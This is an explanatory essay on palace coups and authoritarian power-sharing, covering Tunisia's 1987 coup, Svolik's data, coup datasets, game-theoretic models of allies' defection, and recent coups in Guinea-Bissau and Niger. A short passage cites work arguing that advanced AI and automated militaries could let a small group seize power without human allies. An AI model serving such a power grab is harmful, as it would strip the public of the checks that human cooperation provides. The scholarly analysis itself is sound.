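# Palace coups and the breakdown of power-sharing, in autocracies and at AI companies

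## What a palace coup is and why rulers must share power

In a palace coup, members of a ruler's inner circle force the ruler out but leave most of the regime in place. This is usually how autocrats lose power against their will. Insiders remove far more of them than popular uprisings or invading armies do. Political scientists study palace coups as part of the wider question of why rulers who don't answer to voters still have to share power with the people around them.

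Tunisia had a palace coup on 7 November 1987. President Habib Bourguiba had led the country to independence in 1956 and engineered his election as president for life in 1974. By 1987 he was at least 84 and visibly failing. That October he made Zine El Abidine Ben Ali, an army general, prime minister, and Ben Ali also kept the interior ministry. Five weeks later, according to Stanley Meisler's report from Tunis, *Tunisia Calm as Bourguiba Is Replaced* (1987), troops surrounded the presidential palace after midnight. At six in the morning, a commission of doctors whom Ben Ali had quietly picked reported that Bourguiba was no longer fit for office. Ben Ali announced the removal half an hour later and took the oath before parliament the same day, apparently without resistance.

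Ben Ali, Tunisia's prime minister, had some legal cover for removing President Bourguiba. His proclamation on the morning he took power spoke of Bourguiba's "senility" and claimed the presidency under article 57 of the constitution (Ben Ali 1987). The prime minister did succeed a president who could no longer serve, but the constitution contained no procedure for establishing that a president was unfit. Ben Ali supplied the procedure himself, and with soldiers around the palace, Bourguiba could not contest it.

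Although Bourguiba was ill, his removal looks like a coup rather than just an overdue succession because it was against his will. Western analysts told Meisler that the president could not run the country and was resisting any hint that he resign. The timing also looks political. The CIA's *Tunisia* (1987), a memorandum dated nine days after the takeover, linked it to Bourguiba's insistence that the courts retry Islamist leaders and sentence them to death, which the agency thought would have set off more violence. US secretary of state George Shultz named the same trigger in *Memorandum From Secretary of State Shultz to President Reagan*.

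Ben Ali changed very little else. He dropped two of Bourguiba's closest associates but kept many of the old ministers, including those who ran the economy. He promoted several senior officers and chose his prime minister, Hedi Baccouche, from the party that had governed since independence. CIA analysts, writing little more than a week after he took office, took the small number of changes as a sign that the officer corps backed him. They also listed keeping the party and the army on his side as one of his problems, though a lesser one than the Islamists.

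### What counts as a palace coup

Milan Svolik, in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), defines a ruling coalition as the ruler and the supporters who together hold enough power to keep the regime in office. These supporters are the ruler's allies. They may be generals, party leaders, businesspeople or relatives, depending on the country. In Tunisia's ruling coalition, Ben Ali was an ally until the morning of 7 November, when he became the ruler.

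Scholars distinguish reshuffling coups, which replace the leader but keep the ruling group, from regime-change coups, which replace both. Geddes, Wright and Frantz, in *How Dictatorships Work* (2018), define a regime as the basic rules, formal or informal, for choosing leaders and policies, and they treat it as continuing for as long as the same group governs by the same rules. They record a new leader but the same regime when one general on a military command council ousts another. But they count Captain Thomas Sankara's military dictatorship in Burkina Faso as a new regime, separate from Colonel Saye Zerbo's, because Sankara's faction of the army had its roots in different ethnic groups.

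By that test, Tunisia's 1987 coup was a reshuffling coup, as are most palace coups. But it may not be clear at the handover whether a new leader will bring a new regime. When Paul Biya became president of Cameroon, he inherited a coalition that spanned several regions and ethnic groups. He then narrowed it to his own southern group, so Geddes and her coauthors count his government as a new regime even though he had taken office peacefully, without a coup.

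The word "coup" causes some confusion because researchers define it differently. Geddes and colleagues reserve it for overthrows by members of the military, which is closer to everyday usage. Svolik applies it to a forced removal by any regime insider, military or civilian. Ben Ali's takeover could count as a coup under either definition, since he was both a general and prime minister. The removal of Nikita Khrushchev by Leonid Brezhnev and other Soviet party leaders in 1964 fits only Svolik's. The wider definition is more useful for palace coups because the plotters' advantage comes from their place inside the regime, which a party secretary can have as well as a colonel.

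Rulers can also fall to popular uprisings, which differ from palace coups because the pressure comes from people outside the regime. Svolik's example is Nicolae Ceauşescu of Romania, who called a rally in Bucharest in December 1989 to condemn riots elsewhere in the country and found the crowd demanding that he step down. The protests spread, the army stopped using force against them, and within days a military court had tried him and soldiers had shot him. The army's refusal to keep using force was decisive, but it was a response to a revolt that insiders had not started. In Tunisia, a popular uprising forced Ben Ali out in January 2011, and he went into exile in Saudi Arabia, according to Global Voices' *Tunisia* (2011).

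Rebels have to build a private army before they can threaten the government, whereas coup plotters already control part of the state and can turn its soldiers, money and equipment against the ruler. *Authoritarian Power Sharing* (Meng, Paine and Powell, 2023) draws on the work of the political scientist Philip Roessler for this distinction. The difference helps to explain why coups are often more likely to succeed than rebellions, and why a ruler may have more to fear from a minister than from an insurgent.

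A palace coup, in which allies remove the leader, differs from what some scholars call an autocoup, in which the leader stays in office and seizes extra powers by removing limits on them. *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, a study of irregular changes of power, defines autocoups separately and provides a dataset of them. Geddes and her coauthors describe a gradual version in Venezuela between 2002 and 2005, when Hugo Chávez's elected government harassed the opposition, arrested its leaders and interfered with the media. An autocoup can provoke a palace coup if it removes the limits that protected the leader's allies.

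### The two problems of authoritarian rule

Svolik's book starts from the claim that every dictator has to manage two separate conflicts. The first, which Svolik calls the problem of authoritarian control, is with the people the regime rules over and excludes from power. Rulers deal with it by repressing people, buying them off, or both. The second, the problem of authoritarian power-sharing, is with the elite whose help the ruler needs to govern. Most earlier research concentrated on the first conflict. It treated dictatorship as a small elite facing a hostile population, and explained parties, legislatures and concessions as ways to hold off a revolt. Svolik thinks this picture is badly incomplete, because dictators are removed more often by regime insiders than by popular revolts.

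Dealing with one of these problems can make the other worse. A ruler who faces organised and possibly violent opposition needs soldiers to suppress it. Those soldiers can then turn their weapons on the ruler, or make clear that they could and ask for privileges in return for their loyalty. Svolik gives this as the reason why Ben Ali, who had himself taken power while troops surrounded the presidential palace, kept the Tunisian army small and underequipped as president.

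### Why the bargain with allies is hard to keep

Rulers share power because nobody governs alone. When Bashar al-Asad became president of Syria in 2000, he was an eye doctor by training with a few years of hurried military promotion behind him. He took office because his father, Hafez al-Asad, had spent the end of his life assembling a coalition for him from old comrades, business figures and officials of the ruling Baath Party. Few successions show a ruler's dependence on others so plainly, but all rulers need people to command the troops, collect the revenue and run the ministries. Those people expect something in return, and the power-sharing bargain is the understanding about which offices, benefits and say in decisions they get.

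But the allies deliver their side of the bargain first. Roger Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, considers a leader who needs captains to win a battle and promises them an income afterwards. Once the rivals are beaten, the leader would do better to keep the money. The captains can foresee this before they fight, and if nothing will restrain the leader later, sensible captains will not fight. A leader whom nobody can punish therefore ends up with little or no support.

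This is a commitment problem, in which the parties can't trust each other's promises because no higher authority can enforce them. Parties to a business deal can go to court, but Svolik argues that dictatorships inherently lack an independent authority with the power to enforce agreements between the ruler and his allies. An ally who loses a ministry the ruler promised him cannot sue for it. He can appeal to the constitution or the party's statutes, but this helps only if people who command force are willing to uphold them.

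Meng and her coauthors qualify this claim by noting that even in plainly authoritarian countries, courts sometimes rule against the executive, and a ruler who ignores them may frighten off investors or lose legitimacy. Their clearest case is the American South between the 1890s and the 1960s. The Democratic Party held the state governments through voter suppression and coercion, but it could not simply defy the federal courts, and in 1944 the Supreme Court struck down the party's whites-only primaries. Unlike those state governments, national autocrats usually have no stronger power above them, so the commitment problem is worst at the top of a sovereign state and can be milder lower down.

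Without an enforcer, the last resort in a dispute is violence. Usually nobody uses it, but ministers and generals know that an argument over budgets or appointments could end that way, and this affects what they dare to ask for. Bourguiba's removal, for example, was bloodless but began with troops and an armoured car.

Svolik argues that only the threat of being replaced effectively deters a ruler from breaking the bargain with the allies. He calls a joint attempt to replace the ruler an allies' rebellion, after the barons' right to rebel against the king, which Magna Carta recognised in 1215. It usually takes the form of a coup. Allies can also withdraw their support and leave the ruler to face the next challenger without them, which is the punishment in Myerson's model. In both cases the ruler loses office. One ally's resignation does the ruler little harm unless others follow.

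Removing a ruler is a fitting response to the betrayal of every ally, but hardly to the loss of one ally's post, and those who attempt it risk prison or death if they fail. Each ally also has to guess whether the others will join, a problem that formal models of rebellion describe in detail. A ruler can therefore break the bargain in steps too small to be worth a rebellion.

The threat of removal also helps the ruler. In Myerson's model, a leader does better by gathering his supporters into a court, where they can learn of one another's grievances and bring him down together if he cheats any of them. Their power to remove him gives them reason to trust his promises, which lets him recruit more supporters. The model is stylised, with captains fighting over an imaginary island, so it shows only that the reasoning is consistent. But it does explain why a self-interested ruler might accept a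 limit on his own power.

The same reasoning leads Meng and colleagues to define power-sharing more strictly than most writers do. Under their definition, a ruler who hands out money and jobs must also shift power to the recipients, so that he would be worse off if he went back on the deal. Appointing a separate defence minister meets this test, because the minister deals directly with the commanders of the troops and could stage a coup if the ruler tried to push him out. Many oil-rich Arabian monarchies fail it. They give citizens well-paid public posts in return for staying out of politics, but the recipients gain no means of defending what they have received.

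But a minister who can defend his position by force can also use that force to take the ruler's. The allies cannot make a binding promise not to use their weapons against the ruler, just as he cannot make a binding promise to pay them. Naming a successor creates a form of this risk called the "crown prince effect". Because everyone expects the heir to rule next, he can more easily gather support early, and he may strike first if he suspects that the ruler is about to choose someone else. Bourguiba gave one man both the interior ministry and the office next in line for the presidency, while keeping the power to dismiss him. This combination was very dangerous, though Bourguiba would have had less help in running the country if he had given the posts to weaker men.

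Advanced AI may end this dependence. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a paper on how AI developers use their own systems internally, contrasts traditional coups, which need many human conspirators, with one that a small group could carry out using highly advanced AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that autocrats now need a coalition of supporters to administer the state and prevent uprisings, and that loyal automated bureaucracies and militaries could free them from that need.

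## How often insiders remove autocrats

Svolik counted 316 leaders of dictatorships who left office by nonconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Of the 303 whose manner of exit is known, 205, or 68%, were removed by regime insiders, meaning people in their own government or security forces. Popular uprisings brought down 32, pressure to democratise forced out 30, assassins killed 20 and foreign intervention removed 16.

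The 13 unexplained exits can't change the insiders' share much. It would be 65% if insiders had no part in any of them and 69% if insiders were behind them all. The share depends much more on which exits are counted and who qualifies as an insider.

### Forced removals and other exits

Svolik's total leaves out rulers who died in office or left by constitutional means, so the 68% is a share of forced exits only. According to *Formal Models of Nondemocratic Politics* (Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik 2016), about two-thirds of all leadership changes in dictatorships over the same period broke official rules or established conventions. Multiplying the two shares suggests that insiders forcibly removed roughly 45% of all autocrats who left office, which is still more than natural deaths and constitutional departures combined.

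Even the 45% may understate how often insiders remove autocrats. Colleagues can press a ruler to resign or vote him out under the ruling party's statutes, and such exits can look constitutional. Ben Ali cited an article of the constitution when he deposed Bourguiba, and it was the troops around the palace that made it plain this was a coup. When the threat is hidden, researchers working from newspapers and official records may be unable to tell a forced resignation from a voluntary one.

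According to the same survey by Gehlbach and colleagues, almost half of all leadership changes involved the military and about a third involved open violence. Since two-thirds of the changes broke the rules, at least half of the rule-breaking ones must have happened without open violence, as Bourguiba's removal did.

Both percentages count each leader once, regardless of time in power, so they give a lot of weight to countries where leaders didn't last long. Juan Pereda of Bolivia, who took power in July 1978 and lost it that November, counts as much as Alfredo Stroessner, who ruled Paraguay for more than three decades before a coup in 1989. In *Dictators Who Dominate*, a dissertation on purges, McGovern (2016) calculates from Svolik's data that autocrats served a median of 3.5 years and a mean of 7.2. Only about one in ten lasted 20 years or more. Insiders are the usual cause of a forced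 exit, but a ruler who has survived 15 years doesn't necessarily face the same danger from them as one who just took office.

### Who counts as an insider

Svolik counts as an insider anyone in the government or the repressive apparatus, meaning the army, the police and the security services. That includes both a defence minister who turns on the ruler and a captain from a provincial garrison who has never met him. Only the minister belongs to the ruling coalition in any useful sense, because the ruler never struck a bargain with the captain over offices and decisions. The 68% figure therefore overstates how often a ruler's own allies bring him down.

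However, this count of insider removals may be slightly too low, because Svolik lists assassinations separately, by method, and some assassins may have been insiders or worked for them. If insiders were behind all 20 assassinations, which is very unlikely, their share of forced exits would rise to 74%.

### How coup datasets sort the plotters

Datasets of coups give some idea of how large the overstatement is, although none of them covers exactly the inner circle. Powell and Thyne (2011) compiled the most widely used one, which originally covered 1950 to 2010. They count illegal and open attempts by the military or other elites within the state to unseat the chief executive, and they count an attempt as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. Because a minister and a captain both fit this definition, the dataset measures how often people inside the state move against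 a leader, but not how close they were to the leader.

*Terrorism and the Fate of Dictators* (2017) re-examined Powell and Thyne's events and divided them by what happened to the regime. It used a narrower definition of a coup, which required at least one plotter to be a serving member of the military or security forces. A cabinet seat was not enough, and officers who had already defected did not count. This definition excluded the fall of Afghanistan's government in 1992 and that of Jean-Bédel Bokassa in the Central African Republic in 1979, when French paratroopers ousted him in alliance with David Dacko, who had earlier defected from the regime. There remained 78 successful coups in autocracies between 1970 and 2006. Forty of these, including Bourguiba's removal, were reshuffling coups, which left the ruling group in place, and the other 38 were regime-change coups.

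Sorted by decade, the coders' list looks like this:

| Period | Reshuffling coups | Regime-change coups |
|---|---|---|
| 1970–79 | 22 | 16 |
| 1980–89 | 12 | 15 |
| 1990–99 | 5 | 5 |
| 2000–06 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 40 | 38 |

Both kinds became much rarer after the 1980s, partly because there were fewer autocracies. Their relative frequency varied, but there were too few later cases to establish a trend.

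If the even split also held for Svolik's 205 insider removals, about 105 of them would have left the ruling group in place. That would be roughly a third of forced exits and a little over a fifth of all exits. This estimate is rough because the two counts cover different years, and because the coup data omit removals by civilian politicians acting alone, who probably preserve the regime more often than soldiers do.

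Another difficulty is that the coders classify a coup by what follows it, not by the rank of the plotters. They list the June 1979 coup in Ghana as a reshuffle because one group of soldiers took over from another, even though its leader, Jerry Rawlings, was only a flight lieutenant. They list the 1977 fall of Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, as a change of regime, even though his own army chief overthrew him. A palace coup in the full sense needs both a plotter from the inner circle and a regime that survives, and the published totals show only whether the regime survived.

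Failed coups are even harder to classify, because the coders have to guess what the plotters would have done with power. They looked at whether the main actors were junior officers, relatives of the leader, members of the leader's ethnic group or outsiders to the regime's elite, and then made what they describe as a subjective assessment. In Haiti in April 1970, Colonel Octave Cayard took the coast guard's three working cutters and shelled the presidential palace. The coders treated this as an attempt to change the regime, reasoning that President François Duvalier had pushed the coast guard aside and that Cayard would have governed without Duvalier's family. In April 1989, four officers kidnapped Haiti's military ruler, Prosper Avril, and drove him to the airport to deport him. His guards rescued him, and the plot collapsed when the general the officers wanted as president turned down their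 offer. That general had been foreign minister in an earlier military government, and the coders recorded the attempt as a failed reshuffle.

Two of the researchers who worked on this list later helped to build a larger dataset, Colpus. *The Varieties of Coups D'état* (Chin, Carter and Wright, 2021) introduced it because no global dataset recorded who the plotters were and what they wanted in a form that suited theories of authoritarian politics. Colpus classifies coups since 1946, including failed ones, as reshuffling or regime change. About half of the attempts failed, and Svolik's count of exits leaves these out because the leader stayed in office.

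The broadest registry is the Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* at the University of Illinois. It lists 1,161 events between 1945 and early 2026, of which 472 succeeded, 408 were failed attempts and 281 were conspiracies that never reached an attempt. Excluding conspiracies, 46% of attempts failed, which is close to the Colpus figure. The data on conspiracies are the least reliable, because plots that stayed secret are missing and rulers have a motive to announce plots that did not exist.

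The Cline Center also records who started each coup. Besides a ruler's allies, its categories include rebels and leaders who seize power themselves in autocoups. The registry lists the storming of the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 as both an autocoup and a "dissident coup". So not all of the 472 successful coups were removals by insiders, and many of the leaders involved were not autocrats. The total also depends on how thoroughly researchers search. The Cline Center added 161 events in its releases of January 2025 and February 2026, and it found 113 of them by reviewing Colpus and cases that Powell and Thyne had discarded.

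### Coups and assassinations under personal rule

The method insiders use against an autocrat seems to depend on how much power the ruler holds personally. *Reshaping the Threat Environment* (Chin, Escribà-Folch, Song and colleagues, 2022) relates the degree of personal rule to the kind of threat leaders faced from elites in autocracies from 1946 to 2010. Where personal power was low, elites tended to use reshuffling coups. At middling levels they turned to regime-change coups, and at the highest levels they relied increasingly on assassination.

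How plotters remove an autocrat may depend on what each method requires. Replacing one leader with another is fairly easy while the party or the officer corps can still act together to choose a successor. Once the ruler has filled these bodies with dependants, plotters have little left to take over intact and must bring down the whole structure. When the ruler's control is most extreme, even a coordinated coup becomes too risky to organise, but an assassin needs fewer accomplices, so there are fewer people who might talk.

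The study used about 45,000 observations. These are probably monthly records, which would fit an average of just under 60 autocracies at a time. One observation per country per year would give only a few thousand over that period. Even a dataset this large can contain few events. Svolik found only 20 successful assassinations in 63 years, and the result for the most personal regimes may rest on few cases.

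The direction of causation is also uncertain. Rulers don't gain personal power at random, and one who survives a coup attempt has both a reason and an excuse to concentrate power. Past plots may therefore explain some of the personal rule that the study treats as shaping later ones. Still, the pattern is a reason to read Svolik's count with care. A fall in the number of palace coups could mean that the ruler's allies are content or that they have lost the means to act together.

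### The record since 2008

Svolik's count stops in 2008. The newer datasets record coups but not deaths, elections, uprisings and invasions, so they can't be used to work out what share of exits were coups. The nearest substitute is Archigos, a dataset of national leaders that runs to 2015. According to *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, coups account for more than half of the irregular exits in it. But Archigos also covers democracies, and most of those irregular exits happened before 2008.

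Newer data show that coups have not died out. Powell and Thyne counted seven between January 2008 and December 2010. According to an update of Colpus, 13% of African countries had experienced a coup in the two years to the end of 2022, six times the share four years earlier. By then, nearly all the world's coups since the start of the pandemic had taken place in Africa. Large uprisings also occurred in these years, including the one that drove Ben Ali from office in 2011. It is reasonable to expect insiders to remain the main threat to autocrats, but any exact figure for the share of removals by insiders after 2008, including 68%, would be a guess.

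### Guinea-Bissau, November 2025

Soldiers took power in Guinea-Bissau on 26 November 2025, three days after a presidential election. The results were due, and observers believed that President Umaro Sissoco Embaló had lost to Fernando Dias. According to DW's *Coup in Guinea-Bissau* (2025), gunfire broke out around midday at the presidential palace and the electoral commission and lasted half an hour. Two hours later a military spokesman announced on state television that the army was in control, had suspended the electoral process and had arrested Embaló. The next day General Horta N'Ta, who had been chief of staff of Embaló's personal guard, became transitional president.

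By Powell and Thyne's rules, this was a successful coup, because the military illegally and openly unseated a sitting president and the junta lasted past the seven-day threshold. The type of coup is harder to classify. *Terrorism and the Fate of Dictators* classifies a coup as a reshuffle when one officer replaces another as leader and the regime survives, even if the new leader promises elections. N'Ta came from the president's own guard and said he would restore constitutional order within a year. The paper also classifies coups meant to keep new groups out of government as reshuffles, which fits this case well if the soldiers acted to stop Dias from taking office.

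Dias and others maintained that Embaló had staged the coup because he had lost the election and wanted to stop the commission from certifying the result. His wife, Suzi Barbosa, told DW that the coup was genuine and that the army had arrested him. Under the coding rules, an attempt counts as staged only if opponents accuse the leader of orchestrating it and the only evidence that it happened comes from the leader. The first condition holds here, but the second doesn't, because the soldiers announced the takeover themselves and people across the capital heard the shooting. A coder following the rules would therefore record a real coup, though that wouldn't show whether Embaló had agreed to it beforehand. If he did, this was closer to an autocoup than to a betrayal by his allies.

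Svolik's count covers only dictatorships, and Embaló had just held an election that he seemed to have lost. A researcher who classed Guinea-Bissau as a flawed democracy would leave this case out.

### Niger, August 2026

The attempted coup in Niger took place on the night of 28 to 29 August 2026. Janes, a defence intelligence company, gives those dates in *Attempted coup in Niger very likely expands division between army and government* (2026), and reports from the following days agree. Soldiers attacked the presidential palace, the state television station and the main airbase in the capital, Niamey. The presidential guard drove them back to the airbase and, with Russian troops, besieged them there until they surrendered. Salah Ben Hammou, in allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026), called it the most significant challenge to General Abdourahamane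 Tchiani since he took power in 2023.

This was a coup attempt if the soldiers were trying to replace the ruler, or a mutiny if they were making demands of their superiors. The government favoured the milder reading, describing a "mouvement d'humeur", or outburst of discontent (Moutila, *Niger*, 2026), and state media blamed "hundreds of disaffected soldiers" (The National, *Niger crushes mutiny attempt at key airbase*, 2026). The army did have grievances. Janes recorded an average of 33 deaths a month in the security forces since the 2023 coup, up from nine a month in the three years before it, and most soldiers earned less than $170 a month.

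Earlier protests over such complaints had looked different, though. In May 2025 a unit near the town of Termit took its officers captive and asked for talks with the defence ministry. In August 2026 the soldiers targeted the palace, and a security source quoted by Ehigiator (2026), in *Gunshots, Explosions Rock Presidential Palace, Airport in Failed Coup*, said they had tried to get inside. An armed attempt by serving soldiers to enter the ruler's palace, on the same night as an attack on the television station, counts as a failed coup under either set of rules.

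Its type is less clear. Under the coders' rules, an attack by junior officers on a civilian ruler always counts as an attempt at regime change, but Tchiani is a general, so that rule doesn't apply. The classification would depend on whether the person the plotters meant to install would have kept Tchiani's group in power.

It is easier to say that this was not a palace coup. Moutila describes the leaders as young officers from regional bases, and the troops closest to the ruler fought for him. But if the attackers had won, they would have counted as insiders under Svolik's rules, as Ben Ali did, because they belonged to the army.

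## How allies decide whether to join a plot

An ally who joins a failed plot risks prison or death, but one who stays loyal to a ruler who then falls can expect nothing from the next ruler. Each ally's best choice therefore depends on what the others will do, which game theorists call a coordination problem. Plotters have to coordinate in secret because anyone they approach may report them. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* points out that even once a coup is under way, people on the spot struggle to judge whether it will succeed.

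Boix and Svolik model this choice mathematically in *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government*. Their model gives a formula for how good a challenger's offer must be before the allies will desert the ruler.

### How many allies must defect

Boix and Svolik set total political power at 1. The ruler holds a share λ (lambda), and a large number of notables hold the rest. Each notable has local influence but is too weak to matter alone in national politics. A government needs a combined share of at least κ (kappa) to stay in office, so a ruler with less recruits just enough notables as allies to reach it. The allies' combined share is therefore κ − λ.

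Suppose that κ is 0.6 and the ruler holds 0.1. His allies then hold 0.5 between them, and the notables outside the coalition hold the remaining 0.4. A challenger who wins over all the outsiders still needs another 0.2 to form a government, and he has to take it from the ruler's allies. That is 0.2 out of 0.5, or 40% of them. Boix and Svolik call this fraction ρ* (rho star):

ρ* = (2κ − 1) / (κ − λ)

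The fraction of the allies' power that the challenger must win over is the share of power the challenger needs from them divided by the share they hold. If the ruler's share rises to 0.3, he needs allies who hold only 0.3. The challenger still needs 0.2 from them, which is now two-thirds of their power. If the ruler held 0.4, every ally would have to defect, and above that level nobody could form a government without him.

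The formula assumes that everyone outside the coalition backs the challenger. If some outsiders stay neutral, the challenger needs more of the ruler's allies, so the model may make rebellion look easier than it is.

### What each ally stands to gain or lose

The ruler pays each loyal ally b while he stays in office, but b is zero if he has broken the bargain. The challenger offers θ (theta). Allies who join a failed rebellion suffer a punishment r.

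| The ally's choice | Payoff if the rebellion fails | Payoff if it succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Supports the ruler | b | 0 |
| Joins the challenger | θ − r | θ |

A defeated rebel still receives θ, less the punishment, because Boix and Svolik have in mind someone who would rather be second-in-command of a defeated movement in exile than serve a ruler who mistreats him. An ally who sits out a successful rebellion gets nothing, so in this model no one can free ride by letting others take the risk and then sharing the reward.

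Now suppose the ruler pays nothing, the punishment is 1.5, and everybody knows the challenger is offering exactly 0.9. An ally who expects the rebellion to succeed will join, since he gets 0.9 instead of zero. An ally who expects it to fail will stay loyal, since joining would leave him with −0.6. Either expectation comes true if all the allies share it.

The same holds for any offer between 0 and b + r. Within that range, the outcome depends only on what the allies believe about one another, so the theory gives no way to tell whether the ruler would make a rebellion less likely by raising their pay or threatening them with worse punishments.

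### Why private information gives a single answer

Boix and Svolik remove this ambiguity with global games, a technique that the economists Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme developed. Boix and Svolik assume that each ally hears about the offer privately and slightly inaccurately. This is realistic for a plot, because news travels through separate, secret conversations, and allies have different contacts and trust the challenger to different degrees. An ally doesn't know whether his estimate is a little too high or too low, or what the others have heard.

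Allies who think the offer is worth less than zero will stay loyal whatever the others do. An ally whose estimate is just above zero has little to gain and knows that some of the others may have lower estimates, so he stays loyal too. That discourages an ally with a slightly higher estimate, and so on up the range of estimates.

Similar reasoning applies to high estimates. An ally who estimates the offer at more than b + r will rebel even if he expects the plot to fail. An ally with a slightly lower estimate can count on some of these allies to join him, so he rebels too, which encourages allies with estimates slightly below his. The two chains of reasoning meet at a single estimate, s*. Allies whose estimates are above s* rebel, and the rest stay loyal.

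To find s*, we can consider an ally whose estimate is exactly s*, so that he is undecided about rebelling. He doesn't know how optimistic he is compared with the other allies, so he thinks the share with higher estimates, who will rebel, is as likely to be 10% as 50% or 90%. If a rebellion needs 40% of the allies to succeed, he puts the chance of failure at 40%. In general, he puts it at ρ*, the share a rebellion needs.

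Staying loyal is then worth ρ*b to him, because the ruler pays him only if the rebellion fails. Joining is worth s* − ρ*r, which is the offer less the expected punishment. He is undecided when the two are equal, and this gives

s* = ρ*(r + b)

Allies demand a better offer before joining a plot when a rebellion needs more of them, when the ruler pays well and when he punishes failure harshly. The formula adds pay and punishment together, so a ruler can substitute one for the other and may prefer whichever costs him less.

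The result holds even when the errors in the allies' estimates are tiny, because no ally can be sure how his estimate compares with the rest. With tiny errors, nearly all the estimates fall on the same side of s*, so the rebellion attracts either almost everyone or almost no one.

### A worked example

Suppose that κ is 0.6, r is 1.5 and the ruler has stopped paying his allies, so that b is zero. The challenger's offer is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2, and the errors in the allies' estimates are negligible. If the ruler holds 0.1 of the power, a rebellion needs 40% of the allies, and they will join for any offer above 0.6 (0.4 × 1.5). Offers above 0.6 make up 70% of the possible range, so the rebellion has a 70% chance of success.

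| Ruler's share of power (λ) | Allies' share | Fraction who must defect (ρ*) | Lowest offer that moves them (s*) | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Tripling the ruler's share of power cuts the rebels' chance of success from 70% to 50%. Paying the allies more also lowers it. If their pay, b, rises from zero to 0.5, the chance falls from 70% to 60% against the weakest ruler and from 50% to 33% against the strongest. The same pay helps the stronger ruler more because a rebellion against him needs a larger fraction of the allies.

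The example shows only the direction of these effects. Boix and Svolik acknowledge that the distribution of power inside a dictatorship is extremely difficult to measure. In their statistical tests, they use stand-ins for it, such as how heavily a country relies on a few exports, and examine legislatures and rulers' time in office, so the tests support the threshold formula only indirectly.

### The case for shared expectations

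Myerson also treats support for a leader as a coordination game, but he thinks shared expectations settle who leads. People will follow a leader if they expect others to follow him, and an equally generous leader may attract nobody. In one of his examples, the ruler's income is 90 and the rival has 30 captains. A leader with fewer than about six captains couldn't persuade anyone to fight for him even by giving away all 90, because his chance of winning would be less than one in ten. A leader with 30 captains has an even chance and can recruit each of them for 2.5, or 75 in all.

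The same example quantifies Myerson's argument that a leader gains from having a court that can bring him down. Honouring the bargain with 30 captains is worth about 100 to the leader over time. If the captains can only refuse to help when the next challenger arrives, cheating them is worth 360, because he keeps all the income until then. If their loss of confidence brings him down at once, cheating is worth nothing. Myerson calls the first a weak court and the second a strong court, and only a leader with a strong court can recruit anyone against such a rival.

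In Myerson's model, material facts determine how many supporters a leader needs and what he must pay them, but not who the leader is. Myerson explains that using the economist Thomas Schelling's idea of a focal point. A focal point is something in people's culture or surroundings that draws their attention to one of several possible outcomes, which then comes about because everyone expects it. Royal birth can be a focal point. Myerson cites the Roman historian Tacitus, who reported that Germanic warriors would serve even a boy if he had inherited the leadership.

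Shared expectations also affect which betrayals will provoke a rebellion. The captains will desert together if they see one man's mistreatment as a warning to them all, but the leader can cheat a man they think of as an outsider without provoking a rebellion, even if their weapons and pay are the same in both cases.

Boix and Svolik accept that norms could coordinate allies in this way, but they doubt that norms usually decide whether a rebellion happens or succeeds. Because so much is at stake, they expect allies to weigh the balance of power and what each side offers. Their approach has the advantage of predicting when a rebellion should become more likely, whereas almost any outcome would fit a theory in which only expectations mattered.

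However, Boix and Svolik's prediction of a single outcome depends on secrecy. If plotters can tell all the allies the same thing at once, and each ally can see that the others have heard it, the allies no longer rely on private estimates. Both outcomes become possible again, and a well-timed announcement could determine which one occurs.

Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power*, a study of military coups, argues that plotters win by creating a shared belief among officers that others will back the coup. According to War on the Rocks, Singh sees coups as games of uncertainty, in which officers try to work out which side others will choose, and rejects the common comparisons to battles or violent elections. Australian Outlook describes how successful plotters bluff senior officers into thinking that most of the army has already joined them, which Singh calls "making a fact".

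This may be why the soldiers in Niger attacked the television station as well as the palace, and why Guinea-Bissau's new rulers went on air within hours of the shooting. From a broadcast, every commander learns who claims to be in charge and knows that the others are hearing it too. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* notes that Singh's argument draws on Michael Chwe's work on such common knowledge. A public list of signatures can have a similar effect inside a company, as the OpenAI staff letter did in November 2023.

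Singh's evidence includes cross-national data and case studies of Ghana and the failed Soviet coup of 1991. Coups succeed more often when the plotters hold high rank. This fits Singh's theory, because a general can more easily convince others that the army is behind him. It also fits Boix and Svolik's, because a general usually commands more troops and so needs fewer other people to defect. Case studies are better than the correlation for separating the two explanations, because researchers can examine what officers believed when they chose a side.

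Singh's theory is about soldiers, who may be in barracks hundreds of miles apart. Plotters on a party committee can count one another in one room, but they still need to know whether the committee's vote will decide the outcome.

### Khrushchev's survival in 1957

An ally also has to consider what happens after the plot, since people who have removed one colleague may remove another. Gehlbach and colleagues describe a model by the economist Daron Acemoglu and his coauthors in which members of a ruling group can eliminate colleagues whom they outweigh.

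Suppose four members of a ruling group have power of 3, 4, 5 and 10. The three weaker members outweigh the strongest by 12 to 10, so they can remove him. Siding with him would be unwise, because he outweighs any two of them and could turn on them later. Once he is gone, the other three are safe from one another. Any two could remove the third, but the stronger of the pair could then remove the weaker, so the weaker won't agree. Acemoglu and his coauthors compare this to the fall of Lavrenty Beria, the Soviet security chief, whom the other leaders eliminated after Stalin's death in 1953.

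Four years later, most of the remaining leaders turned on Nikita Khrushchev, the Communist Party's first secretary. In *Prestige, Manipulation, and Coercion*, Torigian (2022) describes their move as defensive. Khrushchev had been pushing aside colleagues who expected to lead jointly with him. In May 1957 he told a meeting of intellectuals, many of them not party members, about his disagreements with Vyacheslav Molotov, the former foreign minister. Lazar Kaganovich, who joined the plot, later wrote that this made a majority of the Presidium, the party's top committee, more critical of Khrushchev.

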